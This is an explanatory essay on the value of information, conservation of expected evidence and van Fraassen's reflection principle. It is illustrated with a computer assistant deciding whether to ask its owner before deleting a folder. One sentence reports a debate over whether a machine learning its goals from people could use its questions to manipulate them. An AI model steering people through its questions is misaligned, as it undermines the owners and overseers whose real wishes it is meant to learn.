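# Questions with predictable answers: the value of information, foreseeable changes of belief, and requests to humans

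## What is odd about asking a question whose answer you already know?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that picks between actions, such as a person, a company or a program, should choose when it is unsure of the facts. In this theory, one reason to ask a question is that the answer may lead to a better choice. If you already know exactly what you will hear, hearing it can't improve your choice, so the question is pointless as a way to get information. Probability theory adds a related idea about belief. If you can predict where an answer will leave your opinion on average, you should already hold that opinion. Both ideas are easy to get slightly wrong, so a small numerical example helps.

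A software assistant that looks after someone's computer finds a folder nobody has opened in years. It can delete the folder or leave it alone. It doesn't know whether the owner wants the folder gone or still wants something in it, but it can ask.

### Credences and answers

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Betting gives the number some meaning. Under a simplified rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone with credence 0.72 in a claim can accept a price of $72 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.

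Suppose the assistant has already dealt with a hundred folders much like this one. In 72 cases the owner wanted the folder gone and said yes when asked. In 20 cases the owner wanted to keep it and said no. In the other 8 the owner wanted to keep it but said yes anyway, because the question interrupted something else. With no other evidence, the assistant applies those proportions to the new folder. Its credence that the owner wants the folder gone is 0.72, and its credence that the owner would say yes if asked is 0.80.

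A *conditional probability* is the probability that one thing is true if another is. Of the 80 folders that got a yes, 72 were unwanted, so the probability that the owner wants this one gone, given a yes, is 72/80, or 0.90. Given a no, it is 0. *Conditionalization* is the rule that an agent should adopt these conditional probabilities when it gets the answer, so that after learning E, its new credence in H equals its old credence in H given E. As the same entry explains, the agent does this by setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to 0, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1.

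| Possibility | Before asking | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner wants it gone, says yes | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Owner wants to keep it, says yes | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Owner wants to keep it, says no | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

The scaling preserves ratios. The first possibility was nine times as probable as the second before the question, and it still is after a yes, because a yes is equally likely under both.

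The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a theory that Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof put forward in 1984, in which the meaning of a question is a set of complete answers, exactly one of which is true in any possible situation. "Do you want this folder gone?" divides the possibilities in two, according to what the owner wants. But the assistant observes only the owner's reply, and replies divide the possibilities differently, because the 8 careless cases fall on the yes side. Real conversations have further outcomes, such as no reply, or "I moved that folder last week", which rejects an assumption behind the question. The example leaves those out for now.

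### What the assistant should do

To choose, the assistant also needs a number for how good or bad each outcome would be, called its *utility*. Deleting an unwanted folder has a utility of 10, deleting one that the owner wanted has a utility of −40, and leaving the folder alone has a utility of 0 either way. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Deleting the folder now has an expected utility of 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 40 = −4. Leaving it alone has an expected utility of 0, so without asking, the assistant should leave it alone.

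The numbers are arbitrary except for the relative distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is therefore three quarters of the way up that person's scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. By the same reasoning, leaving the folder alone is four fifths of the way up the scale from a wrong deletion to a right one, so deletion is the better choice when the credence that the owner wants the folder gone exceeds 0.80.

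A yes raises the credence to 0.90, which is above that threshold. Deleting then has an expected utility of 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 40 = 5, so the assistant should delete the folder. After a no, it should leave the folder where it is. The question is worth asking, as long as the interruption isn't too burdensome, because different answers lead to different actions.

All of this is a theory of how agents *should* choose. It often fails to predict what people do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes at the start.

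### The two claims

With these terms in hand, the two ideas from the beginning can take an exact form.

1. If an agent is certain which answer it will receive, then choosing after the answer has no higher expected utility than choosing now. The answer has no value as information.
2. An agent's present credence in a hypothesis should equal the average of the credences it could have after the answer, with each of them weighted by how probable the agent now takes that answer to be. If the agent foresees a gap between the two, it should close the gap now.

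"Certain" in the first claim means a credence of 1. An October 2025 post, *"Yes, and—" Requires the Possibility of "No, Because—"*, makes the point using entropy, which measures how much information a reply carries on average. A reply as unpredictable as a fair coin toss carries one bit. The amount falls gradually as yes becomes more likely, and reaches zero when yes is certain, because the asker then learns nothing. The reply to the folder question, which has an 80% chance of being yes, carries about 0.72 bits.

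Real requests can be much closer to the zero end. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. For someone who knows only that average, each reply carries about a fifth of a bit of information. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so each of those replies carries nearly a full bit. Strictly read, the first claim counts against neither kind of request, since 97% isn't certainty. Whether a fifth of a bit justifies an interruption depends on how much is at stake in the other 3%.

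The claim is also about the answer the agent will *receive*, which is distinct from the true answer. The philosopher John Searle distinguished real questions, which request information, from exam questions, which request that the hearer display knowledge. A teacher who asks for the capital of Peru knows the capital but doesn't know what the pupil will say, so the exam question is not a counterexample. Conversely, an assistant may be unsure whether an owner wants the folder, but asking won't help if the owner says yes to every prompt without reading it. Such owners would say yes in all hundred cases and mean it in 72, so the assistant's credence after the yes would still be 0.72.

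Finally, the claim includes the words "as information" because a request can serve other purposes, such as showing courtesy or putting the owner's consent on record. Some of these purposes also suffer when the answer is certain in advance. In one of the sketches in Scott Garrabrant's *Yes Requires the Possibility of No* (2019), Bob phrases a request so that Charlie is afraid to refuse. Charlie would have been happy to help anyway, but now does the task resentfully, and Bob loses the goodwill he would have gained if Charlie had felt free to refuse.

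Eliezer Yudkowsky named the second claim "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay of the same title. According to the principle's entry on the discussion site LessWrong, anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction "should just go ahead and update now."

Taken literally, that wording is too strong, because the direction of a change can be quite predictable even when nothing is wrong. The assistant has an 80% chance of hearing a yes, so it can be fairly confident that its credence will rise. But the rise would be modest, from 0.72 to 0.90, while the less likely fall would go all the way to 0. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes still average 0.72. Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) treats "you can't predict that you'll update in a particular direction" as the first and easiest of the mistakes in its title. The average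 change, which accounts for size as well as direction, is what should be unpredictable. Garrabrant's character George believes something with probability 80% and thinks that a search for evidence will likely raise this to 90%, with a small probability of lowering it to 10%. That small probability has to be one in eight, or George's 80% was wrong to begin with.

Here is an example of a violation. The assistant's credence is 0.72. It is certain that the owner will say yes, and its program will set the credence to 0.90 when the yes arrives. So it can foresee a rise of 0.18, with no possible fall to balance it. Either the current credence or the program must be wrong, though the second claim alone doesn't settle which. Perhaps the assistant has good grounds for its certainty, such as a message in which the owner complained about old clutter. Then 0.90 may already be the right credence, and the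 assistant can delete the folder without asking. Or perhaps the owner says yes to everything. Then 0.72 was right, and the program is wrong to treat the yes as evidence. "Update now" is good advice only for an agent that has reason to trust how it will respond to the answer.

### Answer, belief and decision

A question can be called predictable because the answer is predictable, or the change in belief that the answer causes, or the decision that follows. In the simplest case, all three are predictable. If the assistant can foresee every detail of the reply and handles its credences properly, its credence won't change and its choice is already fixed. When it can foresee only part of the reply, one of the three may be predictable while the others are not.

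Suppose the folder might hold the only copies of the owner's tax records, so that a wrong deletion has a utility of −400 instead of −40. The assistant is still unsure what the owner will reply, and its credence afterwards will still be either 0.90 or 0. But even at 0.90, deleting now has an expected utility of 9 − 40 = −31, so the assistant will leave the folder alone whatever the owner says. The question is therefore worthless for this decision. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, states the general rule that an observation has zero value if the best decision is the same whatever the agent observes. So the first claim describes only one way for a question to be worthless.

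An answer can also be predictable when its timing is not. With the original stakes, suppose that this owner is too polite ever to refuse, so the reply is always yes. When the owner means it, the yes comes at once. A reluctant owner usually takes a day to write back, and in the past this happened in 20 cases out of a hundred, all of them folders that the owner wanted to keep. The assistant knows the reply will be yes but still learns a great deal from when it arrives, since a prompt yes takes its credence to 0.90 and a late one takes it to 0. The first claim still holds if "answer" covers everything the agent observes, including the timing. Demski makes the related point that an agent should update on the fact that it made an observation. The alternative to hearing a yes may be hearing nothing, so to count as evidence, a yes "only requires the possibility of silence."

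In the remaining case, the assistant can predict its belief but not the answer or the decision. Suppose the owner, tired of questions about folders, tosses a coin and tells the assistant to delete the folder on heads and keep it on tails. The assistant can foresee that its credence about what the owner wants will stay at 0.72, because the coin has nothing to do with the owner's wishes. Yet if the assistant must obey, its action will follow the coin. By its own estimate, it will carry out a deletion worth −4 half the time, for an average of −2, when it could have had 0 by leaving the folder alone. Poole and Mackworth observe that the value of information is never negative, since at worst the agent can ignore what it learns. But an assistant under orders can't ignore the reply, which would work as a command even if it carried no information.

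That last possibility is the one that matters for machines. If a system foresees a yes and still asks, it either has another reason for asking, such as needing the yes before it may act, or has failed to use what it already knows. In 2018, John Maxwell and Stuart Armstrong disagreed about whether a machine that learns its goals from people would ask such questions, and whether its questions could then become a way to manipulate them.

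## Why must your expected future belief equal your present belief?

Your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow. This rule follows from two elementary rules of probability and the assumption that you will respond to the answer by conditionalization.

### The derivation

P(H) is your present credence in a hypothesis H, and P(H|E) is the probability of H given E, an answer that you may or may not hear.

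1. P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)
2. P(H and E) = P(H|E) × P(E), and P(H and not-E) = P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)
3. P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

Line 1 holds because H can be true in exactly two ways, with E or without it, and the probabilities of things that can't happen together can be added. Line 2 is the definition of conditional probability, rearranged to remove the division. In the folder example, 72 of the 80 owners who said yes wanted the folder gone, so P(H|E) is 72/80, and multiplying by the 0.80 chance of a yes gives 0.72, the probability of H and E together. Line 3 substitutes line 2 into line 1.

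Every term in line 3 describes an opinion you hold now, before you get any answer. Your P(H|E), for example, corresponds to the price you now consider fair for a called-off bet, which is a bet on H that both sides cancel if E turns out to be false. Troffaes and Goldstein observe that the usual formalism of probability doesn't require your later opinions to match your present views on called-off bets. You might, for instance, think harder about old evidence and change your mind.

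*In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) describes two ways to connect P(H|E) to the credence you will have in H after hearing E. You can read P(H|E) as your plan for what to believe if you hear E, or assume you are certain that you will conditionalize. Either way, line 3 becomes a statement about the credences you anticipate. Whether you should match your beliefs to those of a later self you *don't* trust is a further question, about van Fraassen's reflection principle.

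Subtracting P(H) from both sides of line 3 gives a form that is often handier:

0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)] × P(not-E)

Each bracket is a change in credence, and the changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities. An entry on the principle on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical research on AI safety, gives this as D1 × P(E) = −D2 × P(not-E), where D1 is the change after E and D2 is the change after not-E. So if hearing E would raise your credence, and you aren't certain to hear it, failing to hear it must lower your credence. This is the exact sense in which absence of evidence is evidence of absence, though the drop in credence may be tiny.

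### When the answer is certain

Suppose you are certain that the answer will be E, so P(E) = 1. Then not-E has probability 0, and so does "H and not-E". Line 1 becomes P(H) = P(H and E), and dividing by P(E), which is 1, gives P(H) = P(H|E). Hearing E therefore leaves your credence in any hypothesis H unchanged.

An answer that is very likely but not certain can move a credence only slightly. Since P(H and E) can't be larger than P(H), P(H|E) can't be larger than P(H)/P(E). Suppose your credence in H is 0.72 and you expect a yes with probability 0.97. A yes can then raise your credence to 0.742 at most. The same argument applied to the negation of H shows that a yes can't lower it below 0.711. A no could take it all the way to 0 or 1.

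### More answers and more questions

Real replies come in more than two kinds. The identity extends to any list of answers of which exactly one will occur, called a partition. If you multiply the credence you would have after each answer by that answer's probability and add up the results, you get your present credence. Suppose some owners don't reply to the assistant's question about the folder, and the records for a hundred folders look like this.

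| Reply | Wanted it gone | Wanted to keep it | Probability of reply | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 63 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| No | 0 | 15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| No reply | 9 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.60, which is 0.72 again.

Huttegger gives the general version, E[P(A|G)] = P(A), where E[ ] is an expected value, A is any proposition, and G is the collection of propositions whose truth or falsity you will learn. This is a special case of the law of total expectation, E[E[X|G]] = E[X], where X can be any uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. Your best estimate of X now equals the average of the best estimates you might have later. The theorem requires that you already have credences about X and can already express anything you might learn. It doesn't apply to someone who will hear tomorrow of a possibility they have never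 thought of.

The identity applies again after every answer, starting from the new credence. Your credences over time therefore form a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is the present value. The standard example is a gambler's wealth over a series of fair bets. Just as no betting system can raise the gambler's wealth on average, no order of questions can raise your credence on average.

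The same goes for deciding when to stop. Suppose you start at 0.5 and decide to keep asking questions until your credence reaches 0.95. Let q be your chance of ever reaching 0.95. Then q × 0.95 can't exceed 0.5, or your average final credence would be higher than the one you started with. So q is at most about 53%, however many questions you ask.

### Direction and size

You are about to look for a key in a drawer, and your credence that it is there is 0.9. With probability 0.9 you will find it, and your credence will rise by 0.1 to 1. With probability 0.1 the drawer will be empty, and your credence will fall by 0.9 to 0. The expected change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so although you can predict with 90% confidence that your credence will rise, this is no reason to raise it now.

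The direction was predictable in the folder example too. It is also highly predictable when you already believe a universal law. The next observation will almost certainly confirm the law and raise your credence slightly, though a counterexample would send it to zero. You can be as confident that your credence will rise as you are in the law itself. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* acknowledges that the opposite view, that you can never predict the direction, is often roughly right. It is exactly right in symmetric cases, where you start at 50-50 and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

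The predictable direction also depends on how you investigate. Suppose you are away from home and a housemate will text you if they see the key in the drawer. They have an even chance of opening the drawer today, whether or not the key is there, and they won't text you if it is missing. You will get a text with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and your credence will then rise to 1. With probability 0.55 you will get no text, and your credence will fall to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

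| What happens | Probability | New credence | Change | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You look and find the key | 0.90 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| You look and the drawer is empty | 0.10 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.09 |
| Your housemate sends a text | 0.45 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.045 |
| No text comes | 0.55 | 0.82 | −0.08 | −0.045 |

Your credence will probably rise if you look for yourself and probably fall slightly if you wait for a text, but the average change is zero in both cases.

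LessWrong readers discussed this issue in a 2022 thread, *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"*. If every possible observation would move the speaker in the same direction, their present credence would be too low or too high. One commenter offered a reading consistent with the rule, in which almost any observation moves you slightly one way and rare observations move you much further the other way. Another thought the phrase described someone noticing, late, that their beliefs had been violating the rule.

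### What balances a piece of evidence

The housemate example also shows what "not-E" has to mean in the derivation. If E is your housemate texting that the key is there, not-E is getting no such text. The text would settle that the key is there, and the possible rise in your belief is balanced by the fall if no text comes. Someone who instead takes not-E to be a text saying "the key isn't there", which your housemate will never send, may wrongly conclude that the first text is certain to come and therefore worthless.

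This is the general form of Demski's correction about silence: the alternative to observing E is not observing it, which is a much wider possibility than observing that E is false. Writing O for "you observe E", the identity reads

P(H) = P(H|O) × P(O) + P(H|not-O) × P(not-O).

Demski's own example is about dreaming. When awake, Demski can look around, consider carefully whether this is a dream, and conclude that it isn't. Demski almost never manages to run this check while asleep, so it practically never returns the verdict "dreaming". Demski holds that completing the check is still good evidence of being awake, because that happens almost only when awake, but is only moderately confident about this application. In a cleaner example from logic, the axioms of set theory can't be used to prove their own consistency if they are consistent, but a proof of their *inconsistency* would still be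 decisive.

The same correction applies to people who argue for a living. A good advocate will make a persuasive case whichever side is right, so hearing one shouldn't change your credence much. Demski once concluded from this that one should ignore the arguments and ask only why the person is making them, but later rejected that conclusion because it would mean throwing out a valid mathematical proof whenever its author had only looked for proofs on one side. The better method is to estimate how convincing a case you should expect, given that the advocate chose what to include, and update on the difference between that and the case you hear. A stronger case than expected should raise your credence, and a weaker one should lower it, even if everything in it is favorable. If you were certain how strong the case would be and it is exactly that strong, your credence should stay the same.

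### The credence you give to the truth

The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a puzzle about why we should collect more evidence. Suppose all you want is to give as much credence as possible to the truth. By conservation of expected evidence, you should expect looking in the drawer to leave your credence in every hypothesis the same on average, so there seems to be no reason to look.

*The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, a 2019 LessWrong post with a proof by Mark Sellke, resolves the puzzle by distinguishing two averages. Your expected credence in any *particular* hypothesis stays the same, but your expected credence in *whichever hypothesis is true* goes up unless the evidence has no bearing on the question.

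In the key example, there is a 0.9 chance that the key is in the drawer, in which case your credence in the truth is 0.9. There is a 0.1 chance that it is somewhere else, in which case your credence in the truth is 0.1. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Looking will make you certain of the truth wherever the key is, so the average rises to 1. Before you look, though, the credence you expect to end up with is still 0.9 for "it's in the drawer" and 0.1 for "it's somewhere else". The average can rise while these stay the same because which hypothesis is true depends on where the key is.

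In general, as in the calculation above, your expected credence in the truth is the sum of the squares of your credences. This is because you multiply each credence by the probability that its hypothesis is true, and you take that probability to be the credence itself. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of each credence after the answer equals your present credence. But when a number varies, the average of its squares is larger than the square of its average. So if some possible answer would change any of your credences, your expected credence in the truth rises. Otherwise, it stays the same. Sellke's proof uses an inequality called Titu's lemma for the step about squares.

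The improvement is an average, and a single answer can leave you less sure than you were. In the housemate example, your expected credence in the truth rises from 0.82 to about 0.84. That figure averages over a text, which would raise it to 1, and silence, which would lower it to 0.70.

I. J. Good had earlier given a different answer to Ayer, based on what evidence is worth to someone who has to act. The post was meant to give a solution that didn't mention action. The two answers are closely related, because a commenter showed how to derive the principle from Good's theorem by imagining an agent who cares only about accuracy, measured by a quadratic score.

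Another commenter calculated how likely your credence is to move toward the truth in a simple case. Suppose your credence in a hypothesis moves one percentage point at a time, and given what you know, up and down are equally likely. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the next step from n percent is upward is (n + 1)/(2n). That is 51% at a credence of 50 percent and 55% at 10 percent. At 1 percent it is 100%, because evidence can't reduce your credence in a true hypothesis to zero. You can't use this drift to predict your own changes of belief, because you don't know whether the hypothesis is true. Someone who does know can predict which way your credence will move on average. Your beliefs are therefore a martingale relative to *your* information, but may not be one relative to a better-informed observer's.

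### Where the idea comes from

The mathematical identity is old and has several names, including the law of total probability and the law of iterated expectations. Its use as a standard for a person's beliefs over time is more recent. In 1983 the statistician Michael Goldstein published a paper called *The Prevision of a Prevision*. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, used "prevision" for a person's expected value of an uncertain quantity, so the title refers to what you now expect your later expectation to be. According to Huttegger, Goldstein argued from the coherence of bets, and his argument covered expected values as well as probabilities. Van Fraassen's version for beliefs followed in 1984.

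There is a parallel in finance. In *Diachronic Coherence*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms imagines a market in apples and oranges. Today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader can borrow an orange, sell it, and buy three apples. Tomorrow one apple will be enough to pay for the orange owed, leaving at least two as profit whichever price comes up. The profit is guaranteed because today's prices lie outside every mixture of tomorrow's possible prices. Similarly, a credence below all the credences you might have tomorrow lies outside every mixture of them.

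Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* brought the idea to a wider audience with a grimmer example. In 1631, Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, since witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. They also thought a woman was guilty whether she ran away or stayed, because they believed the devil had held her back if she stayed.

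If a judge's credence in guilt is 0.6, and it would rise to 0.8 on learning of an evil life and to 0.7 on learning of a good one, then the average expected credence is between 0.7 and 0.8, whatever the chances of each answer. Either the judge's 0.6 was too low or one of the two responses is wrong. A judge can treat every answer as complete proof of guilt without breaking the rules of probability only if he was certain of guilt from the start, in which case the answers could not change his belief. Spee could notice the pattern because he was confessor to many women and saw what followed from each answer, whereas a person who follows one trial hears only one answer. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason that scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

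The essay concludes that you can seek evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it. That is right about the average change in your belief, but it would be too strong as a claim about the likely result, since looking in the drawer has a 90% chance of confirming that the key is there.

The slogan often attached to the principle, "Once you know your destination, you are already there," comes from the LessWrong entry on the subject, not from the essay. It closely follows something Yudkowsky wrote in 2006, in a warning against arguing for a side chosen in advance. The entry's revision history shows that in an earlier version, the next sentence gave a condition that the slogan leaves out, that a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. Editors later moved that condition to the opening paragraph, so the explanation now ends with the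 slogan.

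## When should you adopt now a belief you expect to hold later?

The averaging rule is a theorem about an agent who is certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Few people can be that certain about themselves. You may expect to forget things, get tired, or be misled by a good speaker. So if you expect your credence in something to be higher next month, on average, you can either raise it now or conclude that next month's credence will be too high.

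### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a norm for this situation in a 1984 paper called "Belief and the Will". He called it *reflection*:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

P₀ is your credence now and P₁ is your credence at some later time. The principle requires your present credence in A, conditional on your later credence in A being r, to be r as well. In effect, you treat your later self as an expert. If you do this for every possible value of r, your credences will also obey the averaging rule.

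The formula requires more than an average later credence equal to your current one. Suppose you overreact to everything. Your credence in a claim is 0.5 now, and tomorrow it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. You know from experience that such claims are true 60% of the time when you reach 0.9 and 40% of the time when you drop to 0.1. The average of your later credences is 0.5, so you foresee no net shift, but neither later credence is trustworthy.

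Van Fraassen's original argument for the principle used bets. Suppose you think there is a 25% chance that by tomorrow your credence in rain on Saturday will be 0.8. You also think that if this happens, the right credence will be only 0.5, because a colleague who exaggerates will have talked you into the higher one. A bookmaker who knows only your opinions can offer you three trades.

1. Today, the bookmaker pays you $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains on Saturday. You both agree to cancel the sale unless your credence tomorrow is 0.8. You think $5 is fair, since you give rain an even chance in that case.
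2. Also today, you pay $0.75 for a ticket that pays $3 if your credence tomorrow is 0.8. This is a fair price for a 25% chance.
3. Tomorrow, if your credence is 0.8, the bookmaker sells you back the rain ticket for $8, which you will then think is fair.

| | Your credence reaches 0.8 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, sold for $5 and bought back for $8 | −$3.00 | $0 |
| Ticket on your own credence | +$2.25 | −$0.75 |
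| Total | −$0.75 | −$0.75 |

You lose 75 cents whatever the weather and whatever you come to believe. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. If you expected your later credence to be too low instead of too high, the bookmaker could reverse the trades.

You might reply that you would see the trick coming and refuse the third trade. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, answers a similar reply with a story about a boy, Pierino, who thinks a block is worth three marbles and knows that in a year he will think a marble is worth three blocks. He can swap three marbles for one block now, and a year later give nine blocks to get the marbles back. If he would refuse the second swap, he won't really think it fair, which contradicts the story. But van Fraassen also gives up on betting arguments as the basis for reflection, because they depend on a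 model of decision-making that may be too simple.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, accepts that the bookmaker wins but disputes what this proves. Some Dutch books expose beliefs that can't fit together, because the bets lose in every possible situation. By contrast, the two trades you make today would, on their own, earn you $7.25 if your credence reached 0.8 and Saturday stayed dry. You are sure to lose only because reaching 0.8 would also lead you to make the third trade. So the loss shows that you suspect your later self of misjudging the evidence. Briggs calls this *self-doubt*, and there is nothing wrong with it if you have good reason for it.

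### Later beliefs that you shouldn't adopt

In a 1991 example from David Christensen, you are certain to take a drug called LSQ, which will give you a credence of 0.99 that you can fly by flapping your arms. If you followed the reflection principle, you would have that credence now. The example shows that expecting to hold a belief is no evidence that it is true if the cause of the belief has nothing to do with its truth.

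William Talbott's example from the same year involves no drug and no bad reasoning. You are eating spaghetti for dinner. Later you will have forgotten this meal, but you will remember that you eat spaghetti at about one dinner in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.10. That credence will be reasonable once you have forgotten, but you shouldn't adopt it now, because you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

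In a 2003 paper, Frank Arntzenius argued that even if you won't lose any memories, you can expect to hold a belief later that you shouldn't adopt now. In his example, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and you walk through the mountains. You know where you are, but you also know that after you arrive, your credence that you came this way will be only 1/2, because your memories, though accurate, would be the same if you had come by sea.

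Another of Arntzenius's cases concerns a prisoner who has no clock. At midnight, a guard will turn off the light in the cell if a fair coin has landed heads, and leave it on if it has landed tails. At 6 p.m. the prisoner knows the time and has a credence of 1/2 in tails. By 11:30 the prisoner will have lost track of the time and will think midnight may have passed. The light will still be on, which will seem to favor tails. If the prisoner then thinks it equally likely to be before or after midnight, the prisoner's credence in tails will be 2/3. At 6 p.m. the prisoner can foresee that this credence will be above 1/2 at 11:30, however the coin landed.

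The prisoner's possible later credences average out correctly if you pick a moment the prisoner can recognize. Suppose that when it feels like midnight to the prisoner, the actual time is equally likely to be earlier or later. The light then has a 3/4 chance of being on, which gives a credence of 2/3 in tails, and a 1/4 chance of being off, which gives a credence of 0. The average is 1/2. Probability theorists call a moment you can recognize when it arrives a *stopping time*, and 11:30 isn't one for a prisoner without a clock.

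Arntzenius concluded that rational people can violate both reflection and conditionalization. In *Stopping to Reflect*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) dispute that his examples limit these principles. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a forum post, also denies that the examples require changing beliefs by any means other than conditionalization. All sides can agree that the prisoner shouldn't become more confident in tails at 6 p.m.

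A stranger problem arises if you can be unsure what your evidence is. Zendejas Medina's *Just as Planned* discusses a case in which you are about to open your eyes. There is a 0.4 chance that you will see a real hand, a 0.1 chance that a demon will make you seem to see one, and a 0.5 chance that you will not even seem to see one. Some philosophers, called externalists, hold that what you learn depends on which of these happens. If the hand is real, you learn that there is a hand, and your credence in it rises to 1. If the demon deceives you, you learn only that you *seem* to see a hand, and your credence rises to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Your average later credence is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.48, although your credence now is 0.4.

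On this account, you expect your credence to rise even though you will conditionalize on something true in every case. The theorem doesn't apply because the things you might learn overlap, since you seem to see a hand whether or not the demon is at work. The extra 0.08 comes entirely from the case where you are deceived, so it is no reason to raise your credence now. Someone who rejects externalism might say that in both cases you learn only that you seem to see a hand. Your credence will then be 0.8 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.4 again.

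### Which later beliefs deserve your trust

Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of the critics' examples resemble the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgment. His revised version, the General Reflection Principle, requires only that your present opinion lie within the *range* of opinions you might come to have. He illustrates it with a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m. and will update the forecast overnight. Someone reads the forecaster's manual and finds that, whatever data come in, the morning forecast will be below 20%. The 50% forecast lies outside that range, which shows that the procedure is faulty without any appeal to bets.

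This version also covers people whose credences are vague, but it is much weaker than the averaging rule. If your later credence will be either 0.9 or 0, any credence in between passes the test, however likely you think each outcome is. Whether the test is a good one still depends on how good the later opinion will be, since someone about to take LSQ would fail it for no good reason. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes van Fraassen's original principle as one about learning, or about favorable changes of belief in general.

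According to Briggs, you must match your later credence if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that whatever you take as evidence will be true. Briggs also assumes that you know your present credences and that the things you might learn form a partition. Under these conditions, reflection follows from the laws of probability.

Almost nobody is certain of both things, so Briggs adds a correction for expected error:

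P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which you expect a later credence of r to exceed the credence that your evidence would justify. If you expect r to be too low, D is negative. Briggs applies this to an example by Patrick Maher. Your friend Persi, a magician, is going to tell you how a fair coin landed, and is so eloquent that you will be certain Persi is right. You think there is a 90% chance that Persi knows the result and a 10% chance that Persi is guessing. If Persi says heads, the right credence in heads is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, but yours will be 1. So D is 0.05, and your credence in heads now, supposing that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95.

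The correction normally cancels the whole effect of the drug LSQ. But suppose there is also a 0.001 chance that God will tell you that you can fly. This message would justify a credence of 0.99 that you can fly, and without it the right credence is 0.001. You now learn that your credence will be 0.99 tomorrow. If you thought there was a 1% chance of taking the drug, your credence today should rise to about 0.09. If you thought there was a 50% chance, it should rise only to about 0.003, because the drug is then a much more likely explanation for tomorrow's credence.

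For the assistant whose owner says yes to everything, D is 0.18, the whole of the rise that it foresees.

You should therefore adopt a later belief early to the extent that you expect to reach it by learning true things, remembering what you know now, and reasoning at least as well as you do today. For example, a scientist at a small university has strong evidence for an exciting hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in that position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if the scientist expects to receive contrary evidence that is true and not misleading, that expectation is already a reason for doubt. The scientist may still have practical reasons for confidence, since without it they might never finish the work.

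### Observers who know more and reasoners who need more time

Your beliefs can be a martingale relative to your own information and still be predictable to someone who knows more. Suppose a coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four, and you think these are equally likely. After one toss, your credence that the coin favors heads will be 0.75 if it lands heads and 0.25 if it lands tails, so you expect it to average 0.5, which is your credence now. A friend who made the coin and knows that it favors heads expects your credence to average 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. You have done nothing wrong, but if your friend tells you this prediction, you have new evidence and should use it.

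Anyone who looks back on a completed sequence of forecasts is in your friend's position. If a vaccine turns out to be unusually effective, early estimates were probably too low, and later studies will have raised them. The forecasters didn't know at the start that this was one of the unusually effective vaccines, so the trend was less predictable than it looks in hindsight.

Lack of time to think also limits which later beliefs you can adopt now. Suppose you want to know whether 8,633 is prime. About four in ten numbers of that size that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime, so 0.4 is a reasonable first credence. But 8,633 is 89 × 97, and the laws of probability require a credence of 0 in a mathematical falsehood from the beginning, so by that standard you were wrong before you started dividing. Yet you can't adopt the result of a calculation without knowing it, and the only way to know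 it may be to do the calculation.

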